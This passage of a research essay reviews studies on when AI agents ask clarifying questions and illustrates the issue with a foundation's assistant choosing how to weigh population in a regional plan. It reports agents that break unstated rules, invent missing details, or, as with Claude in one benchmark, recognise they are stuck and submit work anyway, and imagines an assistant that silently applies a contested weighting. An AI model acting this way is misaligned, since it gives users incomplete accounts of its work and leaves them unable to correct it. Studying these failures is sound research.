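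Newer models fit that explanation, although their success rates show the opposite pattern. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models from mid-2026, including two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in 20,160 runs based on 48 tasks. Agents asked a question in 31.8 per cent of runs when the goal was missing but only 13.2 per cent when it was vague. Nobody answered these questions, and agents succeeded more often with a vague goal, in 25 per cent of runs compared with 12.5 per cent, presumably because a vague goal still gives some guidance. Huang and colleagues estimated that with full answers, agents would have succeeded more often when the goal was missing (36.6 per cent) than when it was vague (31.6 per cent), because they had asked about missing goals more often.

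Missing constraints were the hardest for agents to notice. When the instructions left out a rule, such as which files were off limits, agents finished 77.5 per cent of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the unstated rule every time. They asked a question in only 4.9 per cent of these runs. A population weighting is part of the goal rather than a constraint, but an agent can also finish without it. The assistant can produce a complete fifty-year plan, with budgets and maps, without ever deciding how to count 4 million people.

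### When the answer arrives

In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues reported an experiment on how soon an agent needs the missing information. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' shortened tasks, removed the agents' ability to ask, and inserted a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," at a set point. They made 6,048 runs with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on the tool tasks only, DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025.

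They based the experiment on their bound, mentioned earlier, on the value of a late answer:

value of an answer now ≤ value of an answer at the start × (1 − C)

C is the share of the work that depends on the missing information. If an answer at the start would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and three-quarters of the work already depends on a guess, an answer now can add at most 10 points. The paper defines C as a share of the steps taken so far, which can't be quite right. If the first step depended on the guess, C would be 1 after that step, and an answer could add nothing, even with a hundred steps to go. The bound makes more sense if C is a share of the whole task.

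The value of learning the goal should fall quickly as the task proceeds, because a goal affects nearly every step, while a data source affects only the steps that use the data. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, by how far through the task the message arrived.

| Task and gap | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
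| Tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it at 70 per cent made no difference. These results come from 18 pairings of a model with a task, of which 14 succeeded when the message came at 10 per cent, 9 at 30 per cent and 7 at 70 per cent. The tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so "10 per cent" means after the first step or two. In a 500-step plan, the message might have to come within the first two steps to help as much, or it might help as much at any point in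 the first fifty.

The paper's code-repair results contradict the abstract's stronger claim that agents given any kind of information after the midpoint do worse than if they had never asked. For all four kinds of gap, agents given the missing information 70 or 90 per cent of the way through did better than agents never given it. On the tool tasks, a late message about the goal made no difference. A message about the input at 90 per cent may have done some harm, but the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 amounts to about two of 28 pairings.

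The code-repair evidence is weak too. Each row is based on 12 to 31 pairings, and some scores are higher than those of agents with full instructions, probably by chance. Some repairs took a single step, so the "late" message arrived at the same time as the early one. Together, the results suggest that an early answer usually helps more than a late one, but that a late one often still helps.

Late answers may have helped with code because an agent can rewrite a file, whereas the bound assumes that it can't undo earlier steps. The foundation's assistant could make its work easier to undo by keeping a record of every project it screens out. If the board later chose a different weighting, the assistant could re-rank the housing schemes without searching for them again.

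### How often agents ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which the models could ask questions at any point. The prompt stated that the task might lack critical information and instructed every model to ask for missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

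Pu and colleagues found the same order among these models on tasks from the same office benchmark, but much higher rates of asking, at 87, 79 and 32 per cent. How often a model asks therefore depends heavily on the exact tasks and prompt. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, but their estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes largely from the tool tasks. On the office tasks, where they recorded the models' questions, the timing of information about goals made no clear difference, and even fully informed agents rarely succeeded.

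How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the program that manages the model's instructions and tools. Huang and colleagues ran each model in four harnesses. Agents asked questions in 26.6 per cent of runs in one harness and in about 10 per cent in each of the others. A foundation that switched harnesses could get far fewer questions from the same model.

Ordinary chat assistants asked even less in an older test. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 requests that lacked crucial information. They averaged 12.8 per cent of the available points, and twelve earned less than 10 per cent. Only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked consistently, earning 66.9 per cent, and its score fell after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The scoring treats asking as the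 ideal, although the researchers accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions.

Another part of the test is closer to the population-weighting question because the decision belonged to the user. Simulated users asked the models to make an important life decision for them and said they would act on the answer. The models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended what to do.

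### Gaps that appear only midway

An agent can't ask early about a gap it hasn't found. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that mostly appear only during the work. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore, but 11 per cent when it had only the instructions.

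With full information, the four models, all from early 2026, solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 per cent of the coding tasks. When they had to find the gaps and ask, they solved only 5 to 39 per cent of the database tasks and 1 to 9 per cent of the coding tasks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude noticed more often, but in 45 per cent of one class of failures it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The foundation's assistant could likewise write in its reasoning that population ethics is contested, then rank the plans by total wellbeing without telling anyone.

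Trinh and colleagues score agents with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of gaps an agent asks about and the share of its questions that are relevant. The score is low if either share is low, so it penalises both asking too little and asking too much. An agent that uncovers four of five gaps by asking fifty questions scores 14.5 per cent. The best score in April 2026 was 57.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks.

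Models have since improved considerably. Scale Labs tracks both Ask-F1 and the share of tasks completed, and none of the April models reached 60 on either when it had to decide whether to ask. On the current Scale Labs leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67, MuseSpark 1.3 scores 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32. An assistant from late 2026 is therefore much more likely to notice a missing threshold than the models in most of these experiments.

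Agents can also fail after asking. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, July 2026) tested models from earlier that year on everyday tasks such as shopping and email. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8 per cent of tasks when it had to ask for information and 78.1 per cent when it had everything at the start. Some agents noticed a problem and invented the missing detail. Others asked, got a correct answer and then failed to follow one of the original requirements. If the foundation's board chose the average view on the first day, somebody would still have to check that the assistant was using it two hundred steps later.

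### Training agents to ask

Telling a model to ask may not be enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told to ask either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng instead trained a small model, rewarding each question by how much the user's reply raised the probability that a second, fixed model assigned to the correct answer. A separate reward taught the small model to ask only when a request was ambiguous. The trained model outperformed larger ones on three sets of question-answering tasks, though these tasks are much shorter than writing a development plan. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a similar measure, based on how far a reply shifts the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal.

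Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on longer tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a registered gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It also earned a final reward based on the share of gaps it had uncovered. The model became better at asking and completed more tasks. Training on databases also improved its questions about code, and training on code improved its questions about databases, so it had learned more than which details databases tend to leave out.

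All these methods need somebody to specify the right answer in advance, and Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap without a single unambiguous resolution. A question about population weighting would match nothing on their list, so the simulated user would reply "irrelevant question" and the agent would lose 0.1 points. Agents trained this way could become very good at asking for missing thresholds while learning not to ask about contested values, though Trinh and colleagues did not test for this.

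A developer could instead reward a question whenever different reasonable answers would lead to different recommendations, without marking any answer as correct.

### When to ask about a population weighting

A weighting determines what counts as success, so the results for missing goals favour asking about it early. But the foundation's request doesn't mention population, and the assistant may not realise that the plans will differ in population size until it has looked at housing and family support. If it asked before then, it couldn't tell the officer what difference the answer would make.

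Some early work is useful whatever the answer is. Gulati and colleagues counted the steps that agents took before the message arrived and that fully informed agents didn't take. On the office tasks, agents took no such steps in the first tenth of the work, because they have to open the same pages whatever the goal is. By 90 per cent of the way through, these steps made up 22 per cent of the total. On the shorter tool tasks, they made up 38 per cent after the first tenth.

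The kind of step therefore matters more than the number of steps the assistant has taken. After listing all two hundred projects, the assistant should know that some would increase the population, and it can still ask before screening them by income per person. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents ask before taking any action that depends on an unresolved requirement.

The tests provide much less evidence about what the assistant would gain by asking. A run succeeds if it matches an answer that the simulated user already has and gives at once. The foundation's officer may have no answer, or may change it after seeing the plan, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.78 on the tool tasks has no clear equivalent. In *AppWorld-UL*, the simulated user turns away unexpected questions with replies such as "Please decide it yourself". A busy officer might well say the same about population ethics.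 The assistant would then still have to choose a default, though the officer would at least know that it had.

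## User studies and usage records: how many questions people accept

Most of the simulated users in those tests answered immediately and never got tired. A real user may ignore a question, answer it carelessly or switch to an assistant that asks less. Usage records and experiments give some idea of how often this happens, although none concerns population weighting.

### Records from a coding agent

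The largest record comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading users' sessions, so they had a Claude model rate task difficulty in about 500,000 sessions and classify why work stopped. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On hard tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

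| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops (%) |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12 |
| To get approval before acting | 11 |

Asking the foundation to choose between Plans A and B would belong in the top row. When users interrupted the agent, they supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases. The agent could perhaps have asked for some of this information. Users changed the requirements in only 5 per cent of cases.

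Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, with interruptions rising from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic attributes these changes to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every action.

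The first of these trends suggests that people tire of approving routine steps, but it doesn't show that they would object to one question about how to count 4 million people. Approving an action is different from answering a question about goals, and an agent with permission to act can still ask what the user wants.

The study can't show how much questioning people accept, because it doesn't report whether users answered, how long they took or whether the answers helped. People who disliked the questions may also have left long before their 750th session. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Users may have had few questions to tolerate, since *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), which compares Claude Code with a tool built to draw out design decisions, describes Claude Code's clarifying questions as sporadic.

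At the time, Claude Code required manual approval unless users changed the setting, so part of the rise in auto-approval may be people adjusting the tool to their taste. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check has since replaced this default on most plans. The comparison is also limited because programmers can run the code to see whether it works, whereas the foundation has no test that would show it had picked the wrong weighting.

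In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work badly. The agent had taken a consequential step without asking in 4.2 per cent of these, and had asked needlessly in 1.2 per cent. The team then showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users, who rated needless asking at 1.93 on a seriousness scale from 1 to 5, one of the lowest scores. Acting without permission was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice.

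This favours asking, but less than the ratio suggests. Mittal and colleagues warn that the posts don't measure how common each failure is, and only 14 to 17 people rated each one. An agent that rarely asks will also get few complaints about asking too much.

### Questions beside search results

Search engines have shown clarifying questions to far more people. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied 74.6 million appearances of a Bing panel that shows a question and two to five clickable answers. They report click rates only relative to the average, but a related dataset gives a rough idea of how often people click. In *MIMICS*, Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020) list 414,362 searches whose panels each appeared at least ten times. Only 71,188 of those panels, or 17 per cent, received any clicks. The researchers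 caution that the sample doesn't represent Bing as a whole.

Users could easily ignore the panel because the search results were directly below it. A question about population weighting is similarly easy to ignore if the assistant states an assumption and carries on working. An officer who sees the work progressing and doesn't answer may simply not have read the question.

"What are you trying to do?" got up to 500 per cent more clicks than questions of the form "Which ... do you mean?" The two kinds of question appeared with different searches, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, "Do you mean total or average wellbeing?" resembles the kind that got fewer clicks, and an officer may find it easier to say what the plan is for than to answer that question.

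The evidence on how many answers to offer is weaker. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that panels with three to five answers were consistently more useful than panels with two, which counts against the two-answer question suggested earlier for the foundation. In the Bing records, however, panels with three answers got only about a tenth more clicks than panels with two. In 7.3 per cent of the interactions, people clicked more than one answer, apparently to explore. Some officers might likewise prefer to look at both plans before choosing.

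Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, concluded that low- and even medium-quality questions harmed people's searches, and that it may be better to ask users nothing. *Asking Clarifying Questions*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, gives "What song information are you looking for?" as an example of a bad question. It also reports that good follow-up questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, so the damage from a bad question need not last. Showing only good questions worked better still and took people less effort.

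### When people stop answering

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured how long people keep answering when questions are harder to skip. Participants read a product description, which then disappeared, and tried to find the product again by answering questions such as whether a given feature was relevant to it. They could answer yes, no or not sure, and could stop at any time. The system secretly corrected any wrong answers from 53 participants and used the answers of another 48 unchanged.

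| | Answers corrected | Answers used as given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product (%) | 77 | 38 |
| Stopped because they were tired (%) | 14 | 34 |
| Stopped because questions were irrelevant (%) | 7 | 22 |
| Wrong answers (%) | 17.3 | 12.2 |
| Found the system helpful (%) | 83.9 | 66 |

People answered more questions than a designer might expect, but they were paid, each question took about seven seconds, and they could see the list of products change after every answer. Fatigue was much more common among people whose sessions went in the wrong direction because of mistakes. They also answered almost twice as many questions, so it is unclear whether the number of questions or the lack of progress caused the fatigue.

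The wrong answers matter more for the foundation. In the expected-loss comparison, asking was the best strategy only while fewer than 14 per cent of answers were wrong. These participants' error rates fell on both sides of that threshold, even though they had just read the correct answers. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that 95 per cent of answers were correct in a similar study, with an average of 15 questions per product, so the error rate depends a good deal on the set-up. I expect more errors from an officer asked about the value of additional lives, who has no product description to remember, though "error" may be the wrong word for an answer made up on the spot.

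### Handing long work to an AI or a colleague

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people directly what they want from an assistant on a long task. In their study, *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, 16 professionals who had adopted AI early each wrote two briefs for the same long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system.

The briefs for colleagues gave a general aim and left room to explore, while the briefs for AI included detailed steps, curated background material and rules for when to stop. Participants expected a colleague to infer what the brief left unsaid, but expected an AI to follow the wording and "steamroll" ahead. One participant told the AI to report at least once a day and to get in touch immediately if it was uncertain.

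The participants wanted an AI that would examine the request critically and discuss it with them before starting. They also liked not having to motivate it or manage a relationship with it. This is the clearest sign in these studies that people would welcome a question at the start of a fifty-year plan. However, the participants only wrote the briefs and did not have to answer a week of daily check-ins, and people often ask for more consultation than they end up enjoying.

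A railway-track brief would not necessarily solve the population problem either. The foundation could specify the census, the budget format and the length of every chapter, and still write that the plan should do "the most good". A long and careful brief might even make an assistant less likely to suspect that it lacked something important.

### Limiting the number of questions

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of limiting agents to a few questions. They ran eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The team scored each session's burden as the number of questions plus a penalty for those that were hard to read or not worth asking.

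| Limit per task | Reduction in burden (%) | Share of total task score kept (%) | Share of the gain from asking kept (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One question | 73 | 86 | 49 |
| Two questions | 52 | 92 | 71 |
| Three questions | 36 | 94 | 80 |

The last column is the fairer measure. The third column understates the effect of strict limits because agents that asked nothing already achieved much of the score. The first question produced about half of the gain from unlimited asking, the second another 22 per cent and the third only 9 per cent. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a fixed limit, reduced the burden by just 16 per cent.

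Two professional annotators also compared pairs of conversations and said which was more tiring. When both had the same number of questions, the annotators picked the one with the higher burden score 75 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the score's predictive power came from whether the questions were worth asking. Question length in words predicted the choice only slightly better than chance. If that holds for the foundation's officer, a three-sentence question that explains what is at stake may be less tiring than a short one about the file format.

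Models differed widely in how much each question improved their scores. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model should be allowed more questions the better it is at asking them. A limit of one question would still be risky for the foundation, because an assistant would probably use it to ask about the budget or the regional boundary, which it can be sure the officer knows.

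### How a question can lower people's guard

Clarifying questions take time and patience, and they can also make people check the result less. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) found this effect in a controlled experiment with 180 people.

Each participant used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or planning a trip. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. In the smart lock decision, for example, one requirement was that the lock be installed within a week, and the open preference was whether to install it oneself or have somebody else do it. Half of the participants received a recommendation immediately, while the other half first answered two questions about the preferences in two of the three parts.

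Of the three recommendations each person saw, one was sound and two each broke one requirement. For people who had answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it hadn't. The recommendation always respected the preference they had expressed. Someone who chose to install the lock might get a lock to install, but with delivery in two weeks. Participants could detect every fault by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

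| | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time reading the recommendation (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Time evaluating it (seconds) | 81.0 | 60.4 |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better, but they did not report trusting it more. They accepted 60 per cent of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. People who were asked nothing accepted 39 per cent. Among those who had answered questions, 23 per cent named the fault in a request for changes when it was in a part they had discussed, compared with 37 per cent when it was elsewhere.

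Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the recommendation may make that part of the decision feel settled. Alternatively, a recommendation that fits people's preferences may look well considered. The experiment can't distinguish between them, because the assistant picked a preference at random whenever it hadn't asked. Participants may also have read faster because they already knew the topic, though that wouldn't explain why they felt less need to check.

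Asking users about moral weights is risky because they may then accept the result without scrutiny. Suppose the assistant asks whether it should count additional good lives as a benefit, and the officer says yes. Its report then recommends Plan B, "in line with your priority of letting more people live well". But the assistant has forgotten to subtract 30 from its living-standards index, and with that correction even the total view favours Plan A. The mistake concerns the matter the officer was asked about, which is where Zheng and colleagues' participants were least likely to object.

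The officer's reply also gives the report authority it may not deserve. A trustee who reads "as the foundation instructed" has less reason to ask about the weighting than one who reads "we assumed". If the officer spent ten seconds on the answer, the foundation has in effect adopted a population ethics with little thought, but the choice looks deliberate in the record. Asking may therefore make a later correction less likely, so an assistant that asks and later states its assumption can't count on the full benefit of both.

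The experiment used hypothetical decisions, and a board might read a fifty-year plan more carefully than an online participant reads advice about earbuds. But the participants had every requirement in front of them and still missed many faults, and a trustee would have no comparable list giving the right critical level.

### The case for asking anyway

The same experiment also gives a good reason to ask questions. Participants who had answered them requested changes based on personal preference in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for the others, so the recommendations probably fitted them better. Acceptance also rose about as much for sound recommendations (15 points) as for faulty ones (13 points).

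Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the assistant is right. A decision is correct here if someone accepts a sound recommendation or rejects a faulty one. Without questions, participants decided correctly on 61 per cent of both sound and faulty recommendations. With questions, they decided correctly on 76 per cent of the sound ones and 48 per cent of the faulty ones. Questions therefore improve the overall rate if more than about 46 per cent of recommendations are sound, which a competent assistant should manage easily. But this calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, and accepting a faulty regional plan is much worse than asking for an unnecessary revision.

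It also leaves out the harm an assistant can do by guessing instead of asking. Asking one question about population seems worth the risk when the answer would decide between A and B, as long as the assistant doesn't treat that answer as approval of everything that follows from it.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems check their work more strictly in the parts they have asked about, and tell users which requirements they have verified. They warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make the problem worse. They also suggest asking a question after the recommendation that prompts people to revisit their requirements. An assistant could ask the foundation, "You said more good lives count as a benefit. Under Plan B, 10 million current residents each lose 15 points. Is that what you meant?" Zheng and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

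### Collecting questions

Saving questions and asking them together would interrupt the officer less often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical study of several agents that share one human, points out that people tend to check in for a while and answer several questions before leaving. It suggests that agents have their questions ready when such a session starts, but this isn't a result of its model, which allows only one answer at a time. The model does show that agents should ask more often if they can withdraw a question once they find the answer elsewhere, and that this lowers the total burden. The foundation's assistant could put the weighting question on the agenda for the next board meeting and remove it if an old policy turned up in the files.

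People differ in when they want to be interrupted. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching a household robot about their belongings, one participant enjoyed "chatting while working", another found the robot's many detailed questions disruptive, and others preferred to answer afterwards in comfort. One asked for a way to pause the questions when busy.

The assistant should not hold the population-weighting question until the end, because it needs the answer before it screens projects. If the question is in a long list, an officer who has just confirmed a census year and a page limit may give it the same few seconds. Zhang and colleagues count a message with several questions as one interruption, but their scoring penalises it as harder to read, and they say that future limits should cover the individual questions too. The assistant should probably send the routine questions together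 and the weighting question separately.

### Remembering the answer

Zhang and colleagues also had their agents check each new question against a memory of what the user had already said. At the same limit, this cut the burden by another 13 per cent with little loss in task score. The agents dropped 20 per cent of the least useful questions and only 5 per cent of the most useful. Checking questions without the memory made the results worse, and storing a summary instead of the user's exact words gave only part of the benefit.

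The exact words seem especially important here, because a summary could easily turn "Average, I suppose, but ask Maria" into "client holds the average view", which is a different instruction. The agents' memory had a related fault on the shopping tasks, where they mistook options listed on a product page for preferences the shopper had expressed. A planning assistant could similarly mistake a ministry's population target for the foundation's own wish.

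People also need to see what the system has remembered. When the robot in *EgoAsk* said it had remembered an answer, one participant objected, "I don't know what you remembered." If the assistant reuses a weighting without showing it, that weighting becomes a silent default on the next project, even though somebody once chose it. The assistant could avoid this by repeating the officer's words, with the date and the plan they referred to, and asking whether they still apply.

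### Standing instructions

Experienced users already rely on standing instructions, which are rules they write once for every later task. In Mittal and colleagues' study, changing the agent's instructions was the most common remedy people proposed for avoiding future failures, making up 36 per cent of the total. One participant told the agent not to write any code until they had agreed on the scope. Repeating instructions instead can be tedious. *RecalibrateGPT* (Wani, 2026) quotes a user in a small pilot study who "kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted".

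Agents don't always follow explicit instructions, however. Ignoring them accounted for 13 per cent of the failures in the Reddit posts, more than three times the share for acting without permission. The wider group of failures to follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of reports between January 2025 and June 2026, so agents may be improving. A foundation that writes down its weighting would still need to check that the assistant applied it.

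For population weighting, the main advantage is that the board can settle the rule at a meeting, with time to argue, instead of leaving it to whichever officer is online. The board could do this without choosing a view, by writing, "If a project would change how many people live in a region, show us the ranking by total and by average wellbeing before you rule anything out." A rule like this would have kept the housing schemes under consideration when the assistant screened two hundred projects by income per person, as long as the assistant recognised that housing affects population.

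## Case reports: how policy analysts and charity evaluators have handled the same choice

For decades, government economists, health researchers and charity evaluators have written rules for weighing lives on other people's behalf. They mostly did so in public, so we can see what they disclosed, who objected and what changed.

### A carbon price at three discount rates

In 2008, a US court sent back a fuel-economy rule because the Department of Transportation had put no value on reducing carbon dioxide emissions. The court said that estimates varied but the value was "certainly not zero". From 2009, a working group of federal agencies published official figures for the social cost of carbon, which regulators used to compare a rule's benefits with its costs.

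The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later produced its own update. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives these values, in 2020 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide:

| Year of emission | Discount rate 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 120 | 190 | 340 |
| 2030 | 140 | 230 | 380 |
| 2050 | 200 | 310 | 480 |

In its main table, EPA showed results for three discount rates side by side without favouring any of them, but its breakdown of harm by category uses only the middle rate.

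EPA handled other choices less visibly. Its three models of the damage from warming, combined with three discount rates, gave nine sets of results, so it averaged across the damage models to keep the number manageable. It also averaged over a range of projections for population, income and emissions. The table shows how the price changes when the discount rate changes by half a percentage point, but not how it would change with a larger population.

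The table offers no alternative population weighting either. EPA adds up what all the affected people would pay to avoid the harm, so a year with more people counts for more, as under the total objective in DICE. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), a reviewer who called the report "a huge advance" listed population alongside national income and emissions as things to project. Projecting population is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much the number of people should count, and on that question EPA's report comes close to a silent default. An economist could find the assumption in the method, but someone who read only the table would not know to look for it.

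There is little evidence on whether users kept the whole range. *The Social Cost of Carbon* quotes an earlier official range of $11 to $105 and its central value of $36. A law firm's note on JD Supra refers to "the current interim SCC figure of $51", although the working group's estimates came in sets of four. One note doesn't establish general practice, but it shows how easily a range can be reduced to a single number. Losing the range can matter. A rule that costs $150 per tonne avoided is worth adopting at $190 and at $340 but not at $120, and a regulator who remembers only the $190 won't know that the verdict depends on the discount rate.

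In March 2017, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. EPA then used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent and tried to count only harm inside the United States. The second change was a decision about whose welfare matters, much like the choice between a regional and a national average for Plans A and B. EPA said it changed no other decisions about method. President Biden revived the group in 2021, and it brought back the old global estimates, adjusted for inflation.

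In January 2025, Trump disbanded the group again and told EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon from permits and regulation. In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly required it. An agency that leaves emissions out of its calculation gets the same total as if it had valued them at zero, which was the court's complaint in 2008.

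Disclosure made the discount rate and the geographical scope easy to argue about, and successive governments changed both. The population weighting did not change during the reversals of 2017 and 2021.

### Age weights in the burden of disease

The Global Burden of Disease project, which began in the early 1990s, estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. The early studies, led by Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, did not treat all years alike. They discounted future years at 3 per cent, and they also multiplied each year by a weight that depended on the person's age, x:

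weight = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The age weight is zero at birth, rises to 1.52 at age 25 and falls to 0.71 by age 70. Murray reasoned that children and old people depend on the adults in between, so a society loses more when a young adult falls ill. Discounting was standard in health economics. Its defenders also worried that without it almost any health programme would look worth postponing, because money invested today could buy more health later.

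Critics, including the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson in 1997, objected that a measure of ill health should not also measure how useful people are to others, and that a year of healthy life should count the same at any age. One reply was that everyone passes through every age, so the weights favour nobody over a whole life. This does not hold for a child who dies at two, because that child never reaches the ages with higher weights.

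The 2010 study, published in 2012, dropped both the age weights and the discounting. The table applies the two methods to a single death, assuming for simplicity that the person would otherwise have lived to 80.

| Age at death | Years lost, early method | Years lost, no weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newborn | 33 | 80 |
| 25 | 32 | 55 |
| 60 | 11 | 20 |

Under the early method, the deaths of a newborn and a 25-year-old counted almost equally. Without the weights, the newborn's death counts for 45 per cent more, so even with no change in infants' health, diseases that kill infants make up a larger share of the total.

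Discounting and age weighting can also move an estimate in opposite directions, which is easy to miss. GiveWell's *AMF and Population Ethics*, a December 2016 post by an American organisation that recommends charities, calculates that a five-year-old with 65 years left loses the equivalent of about 36 years once both adjustments apply. The post is wrong to add that using only one of them would give a figure between 36 and 65. With the standard formula, discounting alone gives 29 years, and age weighting alone gives 78, because so many of the child's remaining years fall in the ages that count for more. An assistant that only switched both adjustments on or off together would miss these opposite effects.

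The early researchers had stated their weights and tested alternatives, so critics knew exactly what to dispute. Removing the weights still left a kind of population weighting, because DALYs count only losses. A larger population therefore has a greater burden of disease even if everyone in it is just as healthy. Suppose each resident of the foundation's region loses a tenth of a year of healthy life to illness annually. Plan A then has a burden of 1 million DALYs a year and Plan B has 1.4 million. An assistant told to minimise the burden of disease would tend to favour Plan A without considering whether the extra 4 million lives are a good thing. Dividing by population would remove this preference for the smaller population, but the assistant would then be minimising an average instead of a total.

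### GiveWell's search for moral weights

GiveWell has to compare charities that prevent deaths with charities that raise incomes. To do so, it gives each outcome a moral weight, a number for its value, where doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1. GiveWell (2025) describes nearly two decades of changing its mind about who should supply these numbers.

In 2008, GiveWell wanted to leave big value judgments to donors and hoped to show them the best charities under several definitions of value. By 2017, it was instead combining its staff's personal weights into one ranking, and the weights could shift whenever people joined or left. It also asked donors directly, though only a few. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports that they were hesitant and mostly preferred to defer to GiveWell. An assistant that asks a busy officer about population ethics may also be told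 to use its own judgment.

GiveWell then paid for a survey of people like those its charities serve. The research organisation IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. It described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and asked what respondents would pay for a medicine that cut deaths to 15. The average answer for a child under five was $204, which implies a value of about $41,000 per life saved. IDinsight also asked people to choose between programmes that saved lives and programmes that gave out cash.

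| Source of the weights | Preventing a death under age 5 | Preventing a death at older ages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
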